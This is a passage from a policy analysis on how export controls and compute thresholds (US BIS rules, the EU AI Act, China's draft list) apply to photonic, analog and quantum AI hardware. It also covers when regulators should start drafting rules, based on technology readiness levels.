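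Foundries apply a separate test to the chips they make for outside designers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for it or the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Waveguides aren't transistors, so a photonic processor could stay under the transistor limit however fast it was. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. The rule's own summary mentions no change to the TPP formula.

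Photonic processors could also come under controls on other products. The eCFR list covers some fast modulators for analog light signals. It also covers chips that store or process analog signals after converting them to digital ones, if they make more than 1 to 1.3 billion conversions per second at 8 to 13 bits. Lightmatter's speed implies about 500 million matrix multiplications per second in each core. If each output is converted once per multiplication, a successor three times as fast would exceed the limit, even though the entry is unrelated to AI.

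BIS, the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, introduced controls on quantum computers in September 2024 and aligned them with those of partner countries. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an unofficial copy of the entry, lists eight bands by number of qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits is covered only if its two-qubit operations fail at most once in 10,000 tries. With 100 to 199 qubits, the limit loosens to once in 1,000, and from 2,000 qubits there is no error limit. A 97-qubit machine whose two-qubit operations fail once in 2,000 tries would be exempt, but it would be covered if it had three more qubits and the same error rate.

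This approach suits superconducting and trapped-ion machines. It is harder to apply to a photonic computer, whose qubits exist only briefly, or to an annealer, which doesn't perform the two-qubit operation in the error test. These gaps hardly matter for AI governance, because quantum computers able to speed up frontier training would almost certainly need far more than 2,000 qubits. The existing control would probably cover such machines long before they could do so.

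**The EU AI Act.** As adopted in 2024, the Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training. An auditor can estimate a standard dense model's total without looking at the hardware:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, whether on GPUs or optical hardware. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and can amend the compute threshold as technology changes.

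The estimate doesn't work for quantum computers. If each quantum operation counts as one, a machine performing a million a second would take about 300 billion years to reach 10²⁵. If each operation on 50 qubits instead counts as 2⁵⁰, one for each amplitude it can change, the same machine would take about two and a half hours. Neither figure indicates how capable the resulting model would be.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The announcement by 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce, invited comments until 15 November and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in the meantime. According to 荣 (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least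 10²⁶ floating-point operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten. The size and ranking criteria apply regardless of which chips trained the model.

The draft's chip criteria are less neutral. 荣 lists manufacturing at 14 nanometres or finer and the ability to do floating-point arithmetic among the features that bring chip designs under control. A photonic core made on older equipment might have neither. However, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft restricts design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, in which several chips sit side by side or in a stack. This could cover photonic processors, which often combine optical and electronic chips this way. The ministry explains in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that finished products are exempt, so a company could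 still sell the processors abroad.

The draft's threshold for computing clusters is 10,000 accelerator cards. It can be applied to any kind of chip but doesn't account for how fast the cards are. At 16-bit precision, 10,000 Lightmatter processors would have about the same peak speed as 660 H100s.

### Matching decisions to readiness levels

A regulator has options well short of an export ban, and the cheaper ones make sense at lower levels. The ranges below are judgements for hardware whose rated use is frontier AI:

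| Decision | TRL | MRL | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the technology | 1–3 | 1–4 | There is little to regulate, but a surprising result could change the forecast |
| Fund measurement standards | 3–4 | 3–5 | Laboratories have working devices to measure |
| Amend legal definitions | 4–5 | 4–6 | Drafters can check a new formula against real prototypes |
| Start work on export rules | 4–6 | 5–7 | A foundry is making prototypes, so officials can see which suppliers matter |

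When the two scales point to different rows, the TRL should usually take priority, because a well-made chip that can't train or run a frontier model poses little of the risk the rule is meant to reduce. The MRL is more useful for designing the rule. At MRL 5, one foundry and one packaging company may make every prototype, and a licence requirement could focus on those two. By MRL 8, there may be a second supplier in another country.

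The photonic, analog and neuromorphic systems rated earlier are at TRL 1 to 3 for frontier training, so monitoring is enough for most of them. But export controls also concern chips that run frontier models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, explicitly addresses computing power for both training and running advanced models. Lightmatter's processor got a 5 for data-centre inference with small models, and a strict assessor might give it a 4 for frontier models, which is in the range for amending definitions.

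Some of the amendments would be easy to draft. BIS could say that TPP includes analog and optical multiplication, and that performance density includes every chip in the package that does part of the computation. For bit length, it could adapt the control list's existing definition of resolution for converters, which is the number of bits in the digital output, not the effective accuracy. Companies could then work out whether a planned product would need a licence.

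### When to start work on a rule

A regulator should start work on a rule early enough to have it in force by the time the chance that the technology is ready passes a limit chosen beforehand. If that chance will pass the limit in T years and the rule takes L years to make and enforce, work should start in T − L years.

Suppose L is three years and the tolerance is 10%. Using the invented inputs of the simple model, in which each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and takes two years on average, hardware at TRL 4 has a 10% chance of having reached TRL 9 after about 7.3 years. Work on the rule should therefore start in about four years. Hardware at TRL 6 passes 10% after about three years, so work should start now. The last column shows how the answer changes if AI shortens the average step to 1.1 years:

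| Level now | Years until the chance of TRL 9 passes 10% | Start work | Start work if AI shortens the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 3 | 10.0 | In 7 years | In 2.5 years |
| TRL 4 | 7.3 | In 4.3 years | In 1 year |
| TRL 5 | 5.0 | In 2 years | Now, about three months late |
| TRL 6 | 3.0 | Now | Now, over a year late |

If AI also raised each step's chance of success to 0.9, hardware at TRL 4 would pass 10% after 3.2 years, so work on the rule should start almost immediately. A regulator who expects AI to speed up hardware research therefore shouldn't count on the four-year wait.

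Competition between companies also shortens the time until one of them reaches TRL 9. With five companies at TRL 4, the chance that at least one reaches TRL 9 would pass 10% after 4.2 years if their chances were independent, and after up to 7.3 years if they were correlated.

When to start work on a rule also depends on whether it should be in force by TRL 9 or sooner. At TRL 7 for frontier training, a cluster at or near full scale already trains models for weeks, and a regulator may want the rule in force by then. TRL 7 is three levels above TRL 4, the same gap as between TRL 6 and TRL 9, so work on a rule should start now for hardware at TRL 4 and in about two years for hardware at TRL 3. TRL 7 seems the safer target for training rules, because the trained model could be dangerous even if its developer never sells the hardware.

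The start date is based on one rating, so it should be recalculated when the chip is rated again. In the simple model, if the chip is still at TRL 4 in four years, it will still be 7.3 years from the 10% mark, and the regulator should wait longer. If it has reached TRL 6 by then, the regulator should start at once.

Publishing a rule can be the quickest part of the lead time for regulating new hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made its November 2026 rule public on 16 November, put it into effect three days later, and took public comments only afterwards. But that rule relied on existing definitions of advanced chips. A new kind of hardware first needs an agreed way to measure it, and foundries, exporters and customs officers have to learn to apply the test. Coordinating with other countries takes longer still.

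Some tools need much more than three years. Ansari's figures imply that tamper-resistant meters on AI chips would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy. For hardware at TRL 4, with the same 10% tolerance and TRL 9 as the target, work on a suitable meter should have started eight months ago if it takes 8 years, or should start two years from now if it takes 5.5.

**The tolerance.** A regulator can choose a tolerance by comparing the cost of preparing a rule that turns out to be unnecessary with the cost of being late. Preparing is worthwhile if:

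chance of readiness × cost of being late > cost of preparing

A 10% tolerance therefore fits a case in which being late would cost ten times as much as preparing. A measurement standard is cheap and useful even if the chip fails, so it could justify a tolerance of 2%. A ban that cut companies off from foreign customers would need a higher tolerance.

### The costs of acting too early or too late

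An early rule can burden makers of sensors and research machines without making frontier AI safer. The US entry largely avoids this problem, since it exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. Early restrictions can also push researchers to move abroad, and they show rival governments which technologies to fund.

An early rule may also use the wrong measurement. The first US parameters for AI chips, from October 2022, included how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips. BIS replaced the parameters about a year later in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the National Law Review reports that the new version removed link speed as a criterion. The officials who wrote the first version had years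 of experience with GPUs, so a formula for photonic chips written today would probably fare worse.

Acting late causes different problems. A government can't recall chips that companies have already exported, or take back what foundry engineers have learned about making them. In 2006, the US adopted a new formula for computer performance in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. BIS's definition of this measure counts additions and multiplications of at least 64 bits by "digital computers". AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so the formula misses nearly all of their computation. The US didn't have a separate measure for AI chips until 2022, ten years after a neural network trained on GPUs won a leading image-recognition contest.

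The quantum controls show that a government can act early without overburdening research. In 2024, quantum computers were at TRL 4 at most for codebreaking, one of the main reasons for controlling them. BIS set limits that small research machines mostly didn't reach, so the rule could be in place before the dangerous machines existed. BIS could do this partly because physicists already agreed on how to count qubits and measure errors. No comparable agreement exists yet on how to measure an analog AI chip.

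### What should trigger a rule?

A law could require a licence once a technology reaches, say, TRL 6. The advantage is that the requirement could apply before anyone ships a product. But experienced raters given short summaries of the same technology have chosen levels as far apart as 1 and 8. A company would have good grounds to challenge a rating of 6 in court if another competent rater had chosen 5.

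Deliberate gaming of the ratings would be a bigger problem than honest disagreement about them. American weapons programmes already give TRL 6 legal force, but their contractors want a high rating and have to show the customer their test results. A chip company facing a licence requirement would want a low rating, and the regulator might have no right to see its files. The company could stop one test short of TRL 6, run the decisive test abroad, or declare that its chip is meant for weather forecasting. It could also exploit the weakest-link rule by leaving its compiler officially unfinished, which would hold the whole accelerator at TRL 4 while selected customers used a private version.

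A threshold based on measured performance is easier to defend in court than a readiness rating because a laboratory can repeat the measurement. A rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chips' performance (govinfo, 2026). Regulators could require the same of photonic chips if the laboratory knew what to measure.

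Companies can also get around performance thresholds, as Nvidia did with slower links, but they usually have to make the product worse. A per-chip limit can also miss large machines made from small chips. A Loihi 2 chip has a TPP far below 1,600, but the 1,152 chips in Hala Point have a combined TPP of more than 300,000, about as much as 20 H100s.

A shipment trigger would apply once a company had sold a certain amount of computing power. It would exempt start-ups that have sold only a few test boards, and regulators could check the figures against foundry records. But it is a poor trigger for export controls, because the first large shipment may matter most. It would suit a reporting requirement better.

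A government could write hardware-neutral rules that regulate what any system can do, instead of predicting which chips will succeed. China's ranking test works this way, and so would a limit on how quickly a cluster can train a reference model to a set accuracy. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, already measures training speed in roughly this way. A quantum computer that couldn't train the model would get no score, so nobody would have to convert its operations.

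Technology-neutral rules are hard to word. An ordinary glass lens can perform a mathematical operation called a Fourier transform on a million-pixel image in under a nanosecond, which would take roughly 100 million digital operations. A rule that counted equivalent operations could therefore class the lens as faster than an H100. Restricting the rule to programmable hardware would exclude the lens. Capability tests come too late to guide export controls on the chips used to train a model, because a regulator can rank the model only after someone has trained it.

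Readiness ratings and performance thresholds are probably best used for different purposes. Officials can use readiness ratings to decide when to start drafting a rule, with no legal consequences for the company. The rule should take effect at a measured level of performance, defined so that it applies to any programmable hardware. A company would then gain little by manipulating its TRL, since a low rating might delay the drafting but couldn't exempt the chip once the rule existed.

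### Who should do the rating, and how often?

The rater needs access to confidential test results. The agency that issues export licences is badly placed to get them, because companies would treat each of its questions as the start of an investigation. A national measurement laboratory or a research agency would be a better choice, with help from outside experts in optics, compilers and large clusters. It could publish the range of plausible readiness levels and the component that limits them while keeping the designs secret.

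DARPA's staged checks of quantum computers offer a model for evaluating new AI chips. DARPA has evaluated more than 20 organisations and shares its findings with other parts of the US government. Companies cooperate partly because DARPA pays them. A similar programme for AI chips could start with ten companies. Paying each one DARPA's first-stage maximum of $1 million would cost $10 million, plus the cost of the experts.

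Foundries could supply some of the evidence. Under the US rules, they already give BIS information about certain chip designers. If this reporting were extended to photonic and analog processors made on older equipment, without a licence requirement, it would show when a company moved from shared prototype runs to large orders.

The rater would have to assess uncooperative foreign laboratories from published papers, equipment purchases and whatever intelligence agencies can share. Unlike a cautious buyer, a regulator worried about acting too late should plan for the highest plausible readiness level.

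Most hardware at TRL 4 or below needs to be rated only once a year. In the simple model, a chip has about a 6% chance of rising two or more levels within a year, so annual ratings would rarely miss a jump from 4 to 6. If AI shortened the average step to 1.1 years, that chance would be about 15%. Rating every six months would reduce the chance of such a jump between ratings to about 5%, and would follow the advice of GAO's experts that a rating is valid for at most six months. Some events should prompt a new rating immediately, such as a chip training a full transformer as accurately as a GPU does, or a company booking its own production line.
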